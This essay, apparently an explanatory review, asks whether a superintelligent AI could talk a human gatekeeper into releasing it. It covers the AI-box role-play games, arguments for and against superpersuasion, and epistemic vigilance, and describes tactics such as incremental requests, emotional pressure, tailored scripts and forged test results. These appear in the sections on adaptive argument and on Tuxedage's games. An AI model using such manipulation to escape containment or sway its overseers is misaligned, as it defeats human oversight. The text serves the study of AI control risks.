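# Could a superintelligent AI argue a human overseer out of their own judgement?

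## What the question asks

The AI-box experiment is a role-play in which one person plays an AI inside a sealed computer and another plays the human who can let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described it in 2002 on a web page that opens with an argument between two people. One wants to keep any new AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other thinks an AI smarter than any human would simply convince them. The first does not see how talk alone could persuade someone who doesn't want to release it. The second answers, "It would make you want to let it out," and the first replies, "I can always just say no."

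Both remarks could be true, since a person may still be able to refuse after two hours of talk but no longer want to.

The sceptic's position also has a problem. The sceptic plans to keep the AI contained until the programmers are convinced it is safe, but then sees no chance of being persuaded to let it out. Someone whom nothing could persuade would never release a safe AI either. The plan needs an overseer who can be persuaded by good evidence and by nothing else, which is much harder than refusing every argument.

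Superintelligence here means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every mental task, including understanding and influencing people. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", so the official American term now covers ordinary chatbots too. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the word still usually means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. No such system exists, so evidence about one has to come from present AI or from humans playing the part.

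An overseer is a person whose job is to check an AI's work or conduct and to approve, correct or stop it. Examples are an engineer who reads an AI's code before running it and an auditor who signs off a model before release. A gatekeeper is an overseer who can grant or refuse the AI one specific thing, such as release from the box or access to the internet, and in the role-play she makes that decision alone.

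Any safety plan that ends in human approval treats that approval as evidence that the AI is safe. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a gatekeeper would release 95 of every 100 safe AIs and 5 of every 100 dangerous ones. Her approval is then nineteen times as likely for a safe AI as for a dangerous one. Now suppose the dangerous AIs argue so well that she releases 95 of every 100 of them too. She still feels that she is deciding, and the paperwork looks the same, but her approval no longer helps distinguish safe AIs from dangerous ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, list among the risks of persuasive AI that a system with misaligned objectives (goals its makers did not intend) could sway the people whose job is to audit it.

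### Ways of getting a yes

Some ways of getting a yes involve no argument. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion and coercion as different kinds of influence. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", such as a threat to someone's life. An AI that threatened to cut a hospital's power unless the gatekeeper released it would be coercing her. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the listener can, at least in theory, resist.

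Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which the listener can inspect and reject. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the listener's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, but an AI could also manipulate a gatekeeper without telling her anything untrue, for example by working on her guilt or loneliness. Drawing on work in bioethics, El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish manipulation that bypasses reason, which the target never notices, from manipulation that counters reason by stirring a feeling the target recognises but gives in to anyway, as when a gatekeeper types "I know I shouldn't" and gives in.

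The same researchers concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation, though clear in theory, is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. A superintelligence would make the line harder to draw in two more ways. First, rational persuasion can lead to harm when the listener lacks a fact, as when someone gives good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal and nobody knows the child is allergic to it. A gatekeeper who gets most of her facts from the AI is always in that position, and the AI might be able to mislead her just by choosing which true facts to tell her. Second, the AI may make arguments she cannot follow. El-Sayed and colleagues do not count an appeal to reason as rational persuasion if its technical language is unintelligible to the audience;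 they regard it as disguised manipulation. By that standard, even a correct proof of safety would not count as rational persuasion if the gatekeeper could not understand it.

An AI can change an overseer's mind without undermining her judgement. If the AI is safe and gives her reasons she can check, she should agree. The worry is that the AI could have won her agreement whether or not its reasons were good.

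An AI doesn't need a plan to argue an overseer out of their judgement. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They leave intent out of the definition because it is hard to tell whether a system has any. They cite the engineer Blake Lemoine, whom Google asked in 2022 to investigate whether LaMDA, a language model for conversation, used discriminatory language. He came to believe that the model was sentient, and said so publicly after Google put him on leave. Google had never meant LaMDA to convince him of that. Lemoine was doing an overseer's work at the time, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

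### Scripts and adaptive argument

A fixed script is a persuasive text, or a set of branching replies, that someone wrote before the conversation began. The Hong Kong chatbot in *Efficacy, Usability, and Acceptability of a Chatbot for Promoting COVID-19 Vaccination* is close to a pure case. Users typed the number of a menu option or a keyword such as "allergy", and predefined rules or decision trees generally settled what came next. The designers had prepared material on three sorts of hesitation: distrust of the vaccine, a belief that the disease posed little risk, and trouble getting to a clinic. (Separate software handled greetings and thank-yous.)

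An adaptive arguer composes each message from the whole conversation so far, whatever has been said. A script's next message depends only on which of a finite list of branches the conversation has reached, so any detail that doesn't help pick the branch is ignored. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a version of an adaptive arguer in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. At every turn, their system drafted at least twelve replies, and a second model, which the researchers had trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would shift the listener most, given the dialogue so far.

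Even a very large script could hardly do the same. A script that recognises five objections at each of ten turns and keeps track of which ones came up earlier needs 5¹⁰ paths, nearly ten million, even without allowing for sentences its writers had not foreseen. Script writers therefore merge the paths, so objection number four gets the same paragraph whatever the listener said at turn two.

A gatekeeper might be overseeing an AI that is asking for internet access. Ten minutes in, she objects that a dangerous AI would be telling her exactly the same things. If the AI is following a script, it classifies this as "does not trust the AI" and gives the prepared reply about the safety tests it has passed. The reply is sensible, but she ran those tests herself, and the script has no branch for her remark at the start that she thought they were too easy.

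An adaptive arguer still has the remark in its input. It might concede that its own assurances cannot count as evidence and that the tests were too easy. It might then make a smaller request, for ten minutes of read-only access to one website of her choosing, with her hand on the switch. If she answers that people get talked into large steps through small ones, it adapts its next message to that answer.

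The example makes the adaptive arguer look better than it may be. A reply written to answer her exact words can still be a bad one, and a clumsy concession could harden a refusal that a bland paragraph would have left alone. Some systems also mix prepared and adaptive argument. In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) collected arguments and counterarguments beforehand, with information about when each could be used, and let a chatbot draw on them as it talked. Humans mix the methods too. A player who won in the AI's role advises, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, that a script makes winning easier.

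### What "adaptive" blends together

People often mean several things at once when they call an AI persuader adaptive, and an experiment that tests one meaning can easily be mistaken for a test of another.

Responding to objections means dealing with what the listener has just said. Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) came close to isolating part of this in *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*. They wrote rebuttals to the most common objections to genetically modified food, then showed some participants the whole list and let others pick out the relevant ones through a chatbot. The chatbot had no detectable advantage. Both groups had the same arguments available, so the comparison tests only the selection of relevant answers from a prepared set, not the creation of new ones.

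Personalisation means fitting the message to known facts about the listener, such as her age, politics or personality. It can be done in a letter, without any conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a separate mechanism and see little harm in personalisation itself, since someone with a history of burnout deserves reasons for rest that fit her case. They worry that it makes manipulation more effective, as when a persuader aims frightening messages at an anxious person. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it, and in some versions nine further facts, such as gender and party affiliation. All this information added less than a percentage point to the persuasive effect. In a live conversation, personalising is hard to separate from responding to what the listener says, because a gatekeeper who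 explains an objection also reveals something about herself.

Another factor is volume, which includes throughput, the amount of text a persuader can deliver in a given time, and claim density, the number of checkable factual claims it makes in one conversation. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it could still respond to whatever the listener typed, but its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Like personalisation, volume doesn't require an exchange, since a leaflet can be as long as its author likes.

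Comparing a conversation with a single message mixes up the effects of volume, live replies to objections, and personalisation. The 2025 experiments compared a 200-word text with a chat that averaged seven turns, and the people who chatted got answers to their own doubts and almost certainly much more to read. The distinction matters for designing an approval procedure. If the AI persuades mostly through volume, a word limit would help. If it persuades mostly by answering objections as they arise, a word limit would do little, and it would be better to have the AI submit one written case with no further replies. The obvious step against personalisation is to keep the AI from learning who the gatekeeper is.

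### Four degrees of taking over a judgement

At its mildest, "taking over someone's judgement" could mean slightly shifting their opinion. Most experiments measure this as a persuasive effect, which is the average shift in agreement, in percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a control group. A gatekeeper whose agreement with releasing the AI goes from 10 to 20 has shifted by ten points but still refuses to release it.

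The AI-box role-play tests whether someone can be persuaded to reverse a single decision, which is different from changing an opinion, though Yudkowsky himself calls its results anecdotal. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so they ran a separate experiment in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. This measured real behaviour, but unlike a gatekeeper, the participants had not decided beforehand to refuse, and refusing was not their job. A change of mind may also be temporary. Most of the shift in opinion in the 2026 experiments had faded when the researchers followed up five to ten months later, but even a brief change of mind could be enough for a gatekeeper to open the box.

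Lasting deference means that the overseer stops forming her own view on some range of questions and adopts the AI's. The fading of persuasive effects would matter a great deal here. Burtell and Woodside draw on an older distinction in the psychology of persuasion between an opinion, a person's usual answer to a particular question, and an attitude, an inclination to approach or avoid someone or something. By that definition, the "attitudes" that survey experiments record are mostly opinions. They also warn that a person may appear persuaded but show no persistent change in behaviour. An overseer could grant the AI one request under pressure and be much more suspicious of it the next day, or she could gradually come to defer to it over months of good advice without ever losing an argument.

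The most extreme possibility is that an AI could instill any belief at will. Yudkowsky's claim that a transhuman mind could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal" suggests something close to this, although his role-play only requires the AI to persuade a person to release it once. Others who are alarmed about AI persuasion do not go so far. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that such systems could convince most people of something slightly crazy, such as that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. It does not predict that they could make anyone believe that one and one are three, and it says an AI probably would not need to.

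Evidence that an AI can persuade people to one degree does not show that it can persuade them to a greater one. An average shift of ten points may come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a lot, and neither pattern shows whether someone who had decided to refuse would give in. Nor does resistance to extreme persuasion rule out a lesser kind. An overseer may be quite safe from believing that one and one are three and still say yes once, which is all a boxed AI needs to get out.

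### The competing answers

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could talk almost any gatekeeper into letting it out, however firmly she had resolved to refuse. A second view is that human resistance limits what any argument can do, because people distrust sources with a stake in the outcome and can keep refusing even when they can't answer the argument. A third view is that earned trust is the greater danger, because an overseer no longer thinks to check an AI that has been right for long enough.

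## The view that a superintelligence could talk almost any gatekeeper round

Yudkowsky treats the gatekeeper as the weakest part of the security system. The character who speaks for him in the 2002 dialogue says it doesn't matter how much security the builders put on the box, because "Humans are not secure." The philosopher Nick Bostrom used nearly the same words in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that "Human beings are not secure systems," least of all when they face a superintelligent schemer and persuader. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of the book, quotes the line to explain why Bostrom expects a boxed AI to get out eventually.

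In the tightest box Bostrom considers, the machine receives typed questions and can answer only yes or no. According to a summary of his chapter on control from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he is sceptical even of this, because the machine still reaches the world through a human, and a smart machine could trick her. The summary's writer grants that this might be difficult with one-word answers. If so, the risk of the gatekeeper being tricked depends on how much the AI can say to her as well as on how clever it is.

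Bostrom also lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world. He counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, according to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the book. By that definition, an AI with the manipulation superpower would easily persuade one engineer, but the definition leaves open whether any AI would come to have it. Bostrom thinks an AI that was good at AI research could build the social skills it lacked. The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who rejects the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer facing people to a man facing a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if it is more like an elephant facing a mouse.

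Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their thesis as the claim that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Their online *Resources for Chapter 6* lists questions covered in the printed chapter, "We'd Lose", including how an AI can threaten anyone while it is stuck inside a computer. One possible answer is that it could talk a gatekeeper round. It might also hack its way out, so the thesis could be right even if every gatekeeper held firm. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed against humanity.

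### What human persuaders have done

One argument for this view starts from human persuaders, some of whom have brought others to do things they would once have refused. A superintelligence, by definition, exceeds the best humans at influencing people, so it could do at least as much and might do far more. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points to powerful historical figures and sums up the argument as "if he could do it so can an ASI!" (artificial superintelligence).

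A critic can do little to dispute the second premise except deny that anyone will build such a system. Current AI already raises more money for charity in conversation than professional canvassers do, in an experiment that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 462*. The first premise is true but too weak to establish the view. Human persuaders succeed with some people some of the time, which doesn't show that a superintelligence could persuade almost any gatekeeper.

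Some believers in superpersuasion (persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the best humans) argue that an AI could achieve it by combining the skills of great human persuaders. A salesman and a cult leader each fail with most people, but perhaps they fail with different people, and most of us are susceptible to somebody. An AI that could argue like any of these persuaders, and could tell which approach suited each person, might win over most people using only techniques that humans have already used.

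How much an AI gains by combining the styles of great persuaders depends on whether those styles work on different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of thirty great persuaders can win over one listener in ten. If their successes are independent, an AI with all thirty styles fails with only 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, of listeners. If all thirty win over the same suggestible tenth, the AI wins over only that tenth. The general public presumably falls somewhere between these two cases. Gatekeepers may be closer to the second, because whoever appoints them will try to weed out the suggestible. The AI also has to find the right style before the wrong ones put the gatekeeper on guard.

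It is also unclear whether the famous persuaders owed their success to persuasion. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a blog post that ranks possible degrees of persuasive power, argues that their success depended heavily on their situation. Rasputin had influence over the Tsar and Tsarina of Russia largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son. Steve Jobs was a renowned salesman, but his skill had no great effect outside selling computers and phones. Leaders with a cult of personality had a poster on every street corner. A boxed AI has none of these advantages, at least at first. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the AI could pick human proxies and help them to power, but a boxed AI can't reach any proxies unless the gatekeeper agrees to be one.

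The same post includes a friend's objection that people adapt to new exploits and society pushes back. This objection is stronger against a plan to take over a country than against a plan to win one conversation, which may end before anybody has learned anything. The lower-bound argument needs a case where somebody, using words alone, persuaded a person who had resolved to refuse, which is why people have given the AI-box games so much weight.

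### Faults nobody has mapped

The talk of "secure systems" suggests a stronger argument that doesn't depend on what any human has managed. It has three premises. The first is that the human mind evolved piecemeal and never had to withstand an opponent much cleverer than a human. The second is that systems with that history have faults an attacker can exploit. The third is that a superintelligence could find those faults and reach them through text. If all three hold, the AI could get itself released largely regardless of how good its reasons were.

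*We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* defends the first two premises. It argues that any naturally evolved mind, including an alien's, would be "a kludge of spaghetti code" running outside the environment that shaped it. Such a mind would have "zero days", the security term for flaws that an attacker can use before the defender knows about them. But the piece also argues that a civilisation barely begins to find these flaws until it surrounds thousands or millions of its members with sensors and looks for correlations in hours of behaviour recorded each day. If that is right, intelligence alone isn't enough, and an AI that its builders have kept away from such records would start at a disadvantage.

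Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, compares today's large-scale influence techniques to cracking a password by trying one combination after another. People who use these techniques learn what works on a population without understanding how anyone thinks. Ginis expects future systems to predict for whom a message will work, when, and why. That would be a real advance on trial and error, but a message that usually works on people like the gatekeeper could still fail to persuade her.

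The third premise is the most likely to be wrong. *Levels of superpersuasion* gives the best analogy in its favour. Someone who knows the internal numbers ("weights") of an AI model can construct innocent-looking inputs that force it to give a particular output, and if brains are similar, some sequence of words might do the same to a person. But nobody has the equivalent information about the gatekeeper's brain. Experimenters have triggered and suppressed seizures in rats by activating specific neurons, but they had to insert proteins into the brain and shine light directly on it, and a seizure is a much cruder effect than a decision. The post also points out that two computers can show identical pixels while one runs Linux and the other Windows, and that an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. Similarly, an AI that sees only what the gatekeeper types can't directly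 observe how the gatekeeper's brain works. *The Power of Intelligence* argues more generally that there are limits to how well any intelligence could predict the behaviour of a human brain.

The word "insecure" covers two claims here, and the first makes the second seem more plausible than it should. The first is that a clever talker can exploit people's tiredness, guilt and wish to be liked, which nobody disputes. The second is that some hidden string of words would make a person comply even if they had firmly refused. This is a conjecture, and no one has produced an example.

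### Arguments nobody has thought of

The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue says that he "can't imagine anything that even a transhuman could say" to change his mind. Yudkowsky answers that when people can't think of an argument that would convince them, it means only that their search hasn't found one yet. On this view, the gatekeeper is confident because she can't imagine a winning argument, but her imagination covers only a small part of what a far more intelligent mind could consider, so her failure to imagine one is very weak evidence that none exists.

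If a gatekeeper tries and fails to think of an argument that would persuade her, how little that should reassure her depends on how good her search is. Suppose that if such an argument existed, an afternoon's hard thought would give her a 5 percent chance of finding it. She would then find nothing 95 times in 100 if there is such an argument, and 100 times in 100 if there isn't. The likelihood ratio (how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false) is 100 to 95 in favour of her being safe. That is barely more than one, so finding nothing should hardly change her confidence.

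This seems to me-proof against most objections, but it is purely defensive.

Yudkowsky tells readers who want to know how he won his AI-box games to "learn to respect the unknown unknowns." Unknown unknowns are a reason to be less confident that a gatekeeper would refuse, but they cannot show that a winning argument exists, so the case that the AI would win needs other support. The same reasoning would equally support the claim that a superintelligence could bend spoons by thought.

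### Yudkowsky's games

Yudkowsky offered the AI-box experiment to people who said they could not imagine losing as the gatekeeper. In March 2002 he played the AI against Nathan Russell and promised to pay him $10 if the AI stayed in the box. In July he played against David McFadzean with $20 at stake. Both men let the AI out.

The only rules the players agreed on in those two games were to keep the conversation secret and to talk for at least two hours. After his second win, Yudkowsky wrote the long protocol that later players follow. He says that he voluntarily kept to the AI's half of it in both games, and that he wishes he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half.

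Under the protocol, the AI player can use any means of persuasion, including unethical ones, except real bribes or threats. The AI character can promise the gatekeeper anything, but the person playing it can't offer her $100. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Typing "You are out" by mistake doesn't count, and neither does accepting a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape.

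The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up, but she can resist by logic, bad logic, flat refusal or dropping out of character. She can't stall by asking for a week to think, because the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If she demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both must treat it as real. The AI player also decides the results of any test she runs and the history of how the AI came to exist. She can ignore all of it, as in Yudkowsky's sample reply, "I don't care how you were built, I'm not letting you out."

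Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky's reason is that people who read a transcript would say they would never have fallen for that particular argument, and would go on believing themselves safe. He has since added only that there was no clever trick and that he did it the hard way.

People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He thought these challengers were more curious than convinced, but the money tempted him, and he played three more games after checking that they could afford to lose. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked who he became when he was losing. The gatekeeper who lost says he intended to be indifferent to the money because he was interested in Yudkowsky's methods. He doubts that Yudkowsky could have beaten anyone with a real motive to win.

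### Other players

The fullest accounts come from a player called Tuxedage. After losing a first game as the AI, Tuxedage played twice more in 2013 and described both games in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage won one as gatekeeper. In the other, Tuxedage played the AI and persuaded a gatekeeper called SoundLogic to release it, under altered rules that stopped the gatekeeper from doing other things during the game or typing "k" after every message. SoundLogic had wanted to play out of curiosity about what sort of argument could work. When a reader later asked whether the decision still stood, SoundLogic said it didn't, and suggested the game had induced a "let the AI out of the box phase".

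Tuxedage doesn't believe in an easy, universal trigger for controlling people but suspects that each person may have a difficult one of their own, which the AI player has to find. Tuxedage advises against friends playing each other, partly because a friend can tailor the arguments better. Tuxedage also recommends preparing a script to make up for the lack of time to think during the game. The other advice is to control the pace and use arguments that the gatekeeper has never heard. Much of this is meant for someone who thinks and types at human speed, and a superintelligence would have less need to prepare in advance.

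The next two gatekeepers were the highest bidders. Each paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 in total if the AI had got out. Tuxedage reports in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that both gatekeepers won.

The first, Alexei, negotiated a rule change that let him, rather than the AI player, decide the facts of the imaginary world. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day he kept it locked up, he could reply that in this world nobody died. Tuxedage knew Alexei and knew he was a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by their total consequences for well-being), but misjudged which attacks would work on him. After two and a half hours Alexei had to leave. He had put his chance of losing at 2 percent, but afterwards he wrote that he had come close to losing a couple of times and would have lost under the original rules. He added that being unable to think of a persuasive argument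 is a terrible way to estimate one's chance of being persuaded.

The second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours. He had read Tuxedage's earlier posts, knew how much the games relied on scripts, and used deception to disrupt the script. Tuxedage realised this only late in the game. The gatekeeper had expected to win easily by taking nothing seriously, until one move forced him to care about the discussion. He says he spotted what was happening just before it was too late. Knowing the opponent helped the defender more than the attacker in this game, and an AI that had talked to many gatekeepers might face the same problem if those gatekeepers shared what they had learned.

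After these games, Tuxedage posted a record of three wins and three losses, but that includes at least one win as gatekeeper. Tuxedage won one of four games as the AI.

Another AI player spent two hours and twenty minutes with a gatekeeper who behaved like a government office. A proposed test would turn out to be illegal, or the gatekeeper would have to check with someone and come back with a clarifying question. The AI never got out of its box, so the gatekeeper won under Yudkowsky's rules, even though the AI had gained access to the medical databases of five hundred hospitals, round-the-clock video from mobile phones, and permission to release nanobots of its own design into the atmosphere.

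*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a game against a housemate called Ra. They typed to each other from separate rooms for about four hours, with no money at stake. Datawitch at first thought the game was a waste of time because it was impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal ability, but lost and ended the game face down on the desk. Ra knew Datawitch well, and Datawitch remarks that an AI with access to years of private chat logs would too.

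### How much the games can bear

AI players won five of the twelve games described here, but that isn't a reliable estimate of their success rate, because a gatekeeper who simply says no for two hours has little to write about. Two readers of Datawitch's account mentioned in passing that they had won as gatekeepers, and one of them wondered how many other easy wins had gone unreported.

The gatekeepers were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing an AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded. These people may have been easier to persuade than they sound, because their confidence could have left them unprepared and they already took arguments about superintelligence seriously enough to spend an evening on them. Someone who finds the subject silly might be much harder to persuade. The cryptographer Hal Finney suggested that third parties question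 the gatekeeper in public before the game to show how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was. This would at least help outsiders judge what the AI player had overcome.

Secrecy weakens the evidence from these games more. Ron Garret suggested that the AI player might simply have sent the gatekeeper $500 and promised another $500 for saying the right thing, which he thought overwhelmingly more probable than a win by argument. He called secret experimental protocols "anathema to science". A gatekeeper might also give in on purpose, to make people worry about AI. Bribery seems less likely in Yudkowsky's case, because he went on to play two games for large sums and lost both, which would be odd if he had been buying his wins. The evidence against bribery is stronger for Tuxedage's games, because outsiders read the logs of his win over SoundLogic and of his game with an anonymous gatekeeper. They confirmed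 that the players had kept to the rules, but couldn't confirm that the gatekeepers had tried hard.

One of the two players in Datawitch's game defends the secrecy for a different reason from Yudkowsky's. The player said many things during the game that were not meant for publication, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. One reader suggested, as a compromise, that a trusted third party read the log and answer a few set questions, such as whether any real money changed hands.

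The gatekeepers knew that they were talking to a person and that nothing would happen if they gave in. *Levels of superpersuasion* considers this decisive, and adds that prisons hold human-level intelligences quite well, although prisoners can talk to their guards. Yudkowsky's record is consistent with the stakes making a difference. He won both games played for $10 or $20 and one of the three played for serious money, and the gatekeeper in that one says he was trying not to care about the money. Five games are too few to separate the effect of the stakes from everything else that differed between them. After Datawitch's post, one reader offered to play gatekeeper at ten to one, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000. Anyone playing the AI with a better than one in eleven chance of winning would profit on average. Another reader had been thinking up ways to manipulate people, but decided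 once the bets appeared that these methods probably wouldn't work.

However, real stakes would give a gatekeeper stronger reasons both to refuse and to agree. They would have far more to fear from releasing a real superintelligence, but the cure for cancer it offers might also save real patients.

The two-hour minimum also favours the AI, because a real gatekeeper could walk away. But the rule is fairer than it looks, because people build an AI to get something out of it, and somebody has to read what it writes. Datawitch also points out that two hours is very short compared with an eight-hour shift every day.

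I would be harder on the rule that lets the AI player dictate test results.

The protocol justifies this rule by assuming an AI advanced enough to rewrite its own code and disguise its own thoughts. That may be a fair picture of a superintelligence, but the rule lets the AI use forged evidence as well as argument, so a win under it doesn't show what argument can do alone. Alexei, who had the rule reversed, believes he would have lost under the original version.

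Other biases understate a superintelligence's chances. The AI player is only human, and the rules give no credit for hospital databases and nanobots. The gatekeepers who won were also much less confident afterwards. The anonymous one had given Tuxedage less than a 1 percent chance against him, but afterwards gave Tuxedage a 90 percent chance against an average person. Tuxedage wonders whether that was due to skill, or whether people who have paid $300 for an experience like to believe it was a good one.

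Yudkowsky leaves readers to decide, by their own philosophy of science, whether such anecdotal evidence is better than none. If even one of the losses was honest, it shows that a person can be certain of refusing and still give in to an opponent with only human intelligence. One reader of Datawitch's post thinks this still matters in practice, because AI companies rely partly on staff who read a model's output and decide whether to approve it for contact with the world. Many of those staff, the reader thinks, would say that nobody could talk them into a wrong approval. Someone who let Yudkowsky out of the box still favours boxing where it makes sense, and didn't think that losing the game had taught him an argument that would defeat every box.

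### The arguments without the games

The argument from unknown methods doesn't depend on the games, though they provide some good illustrations of it, including Alexei's. A gatekeeper's failure to imagine a winning argument is weak evidence that none exists, but this doesn't show that the AI would win.

The lower-bound argument loses more support, because the games were its only examples of a person using text alone to persuade someone who had resolved to refuse. History's great persuaders mostly had money, crowds or luck on their side. The argument still supports the modest conclusion that a superintelligence could talk some gatekeepers round, since some people do give in to human persuaders. That conclusion extends to almost any gatekeeper only if different persuaders win over very different people and the AI could quickly tell which kind of person it was talking to.

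The argument from the insecure mind is barely weakened, because the games hardly supported it to begin with. Yudkowsky denies having used a special trick, and Tuxedage's advice about emotion, pace and preparation describes familiar ways to exploit familiar weaknesses. Human minds may still have stranger faults, and some other mind might be able to find them through text alone. Of the three arguments, only this one would justify the full claim about almost any gatekeeper, but it has the least evidence behind it.

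An AI might not need to be able to persuade almost every gatekeeper. If fifty gatekeepers in separate places could each release a copy of it, and it had a one in twenty chance of persuading each of them, the chance that at least one would release it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, provided their decisions were independent.

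## The view that human resistance limits what any argument can do

The one-in-twenty figure in that calculation is invented, and people who hold the second view think it is far too high for a gatekeeper who knows she is talking to a superintelligence. They say she can distrust it and keep refusing even if she can't out-argue it.

### Epistemic vigilance

Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for the habits by which people check sources and arguments before accepting them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues defend the idea with an evolutionary argument in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). Listeners learn a great deal from other people, but speakers can often gain by misleading them. If listening had harmed our ancestors more than it helped them, they would have evolved to stop. People still listen to one another, so they must be able to tell honest messages from dishonest ones well enough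 to benefit from listening overall.

This argument is about averages, so it would still hold if one speaker in a million could deceive anybody. Such speakers would be too rare to make listening do more harm than good overall.

Hugo Mercier, another author of that paper, developed the idea in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and described the checks in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A listener first compares a message with what she already believes. If the two clash, she tends to reject the message unless a good argument or a trusted source supports it. Her trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and has any reason to share it. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, a friend who knows all about Japanese prints deserves less trust when she has one to sell.

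People also check harder when a mistake would matter to them. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people believe first and check afterwards. But the participants had no reason to care what the words meant. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would have consequences, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

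### What the theory predicts in the box

All of these checks count against a boxed AI. The gatekeeper already believes the AI should stay boxed, the AI is asking for something, and a mistake could be catastrophic. Mercier compares this sort of situation to poker, where he wouldn't believe even his brother if he told him to fold. His brother would say that with a strong hand or a weak one, so the advice is almost no evidence of which he holds. An assurance of safety from a boxed AI is equally uninformative, because an unsafe AI would offer it too.

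Mercier says research suggests that people who are tired or distracted stop changing their minds at all. If so, an AI that wore the gatekeeper down would make them harder to persuade. His most extreme case is the Korean War, when captors starved and beat prisoners, kept them awake and made them read Mao for hours. By his account the captors made almost no converts, and even those few went home once they could.

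Stubbornness protects a gatekeeper because she refuses by default, but it would not protect an overseer who approves two hundred routine requests a day and is too tired to think about the next one.

The theory has a more serious gap. Distrust of a speaker is a good reason to ignore what the speaker merely asserts, but an argument also offers steps that the listener can check for herself. Sperber and colleagues take this point from the philosopher Paul Grice, who noted that someone presenting a logical argument expects the listener to accept the conclusion because of the premises, not out of trust. In Mercier's own laboratory studies, people who felt sure of a wrong answer to a small logical problem gave it up quite easily when someone showed them why it was wrong. He also cites Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert, who by his account abandoned a project they had spent years on as soon as they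 read Kurt Gödel's proof that it could not succeed.

Even on Mercier's account, a good enough argument can overturn a firm resolution, but the listener has to judge whether it is good enough. If the gatekeeper knows she can't judge it, Mercier would expect her to ignore it, which keeps the AI confined. She is in danger when she wrongly thinks she can judge it, and an AI that understands the subject far better than she does would be well placed to find those cases.

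Critics also object that vigilance evolved to guard against human speakers. Mercier's interviewer raised a version of this objection, comparing modern persuasion to snack food that thousands of food scientists have designed to defeat our sense of what is good to eat. Mercier accepts the comparison but thinks people overestimate what it shows, since even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about a tenth. He thinks people in the modern world more often err by rejecting true information than by accepting false information.

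That is some reassurance about human persuaders such as advertisers. People protect themselves more by using what they know of a speaker's interests and record than by spotting liars. Sperber and colleagues say even trained people are bad at spotting liars, even when the liar is three years old. A gatekeeper can know an AI's interests and record if her employers tell her. But she probably also assumes that an argument is usually sound if it survives an hour of her best objections. This rule of thumb works with humans because few people could build a false argument that good. A superintelligence could, and nothing in her experience would have taught her to allow for that.

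### The prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*

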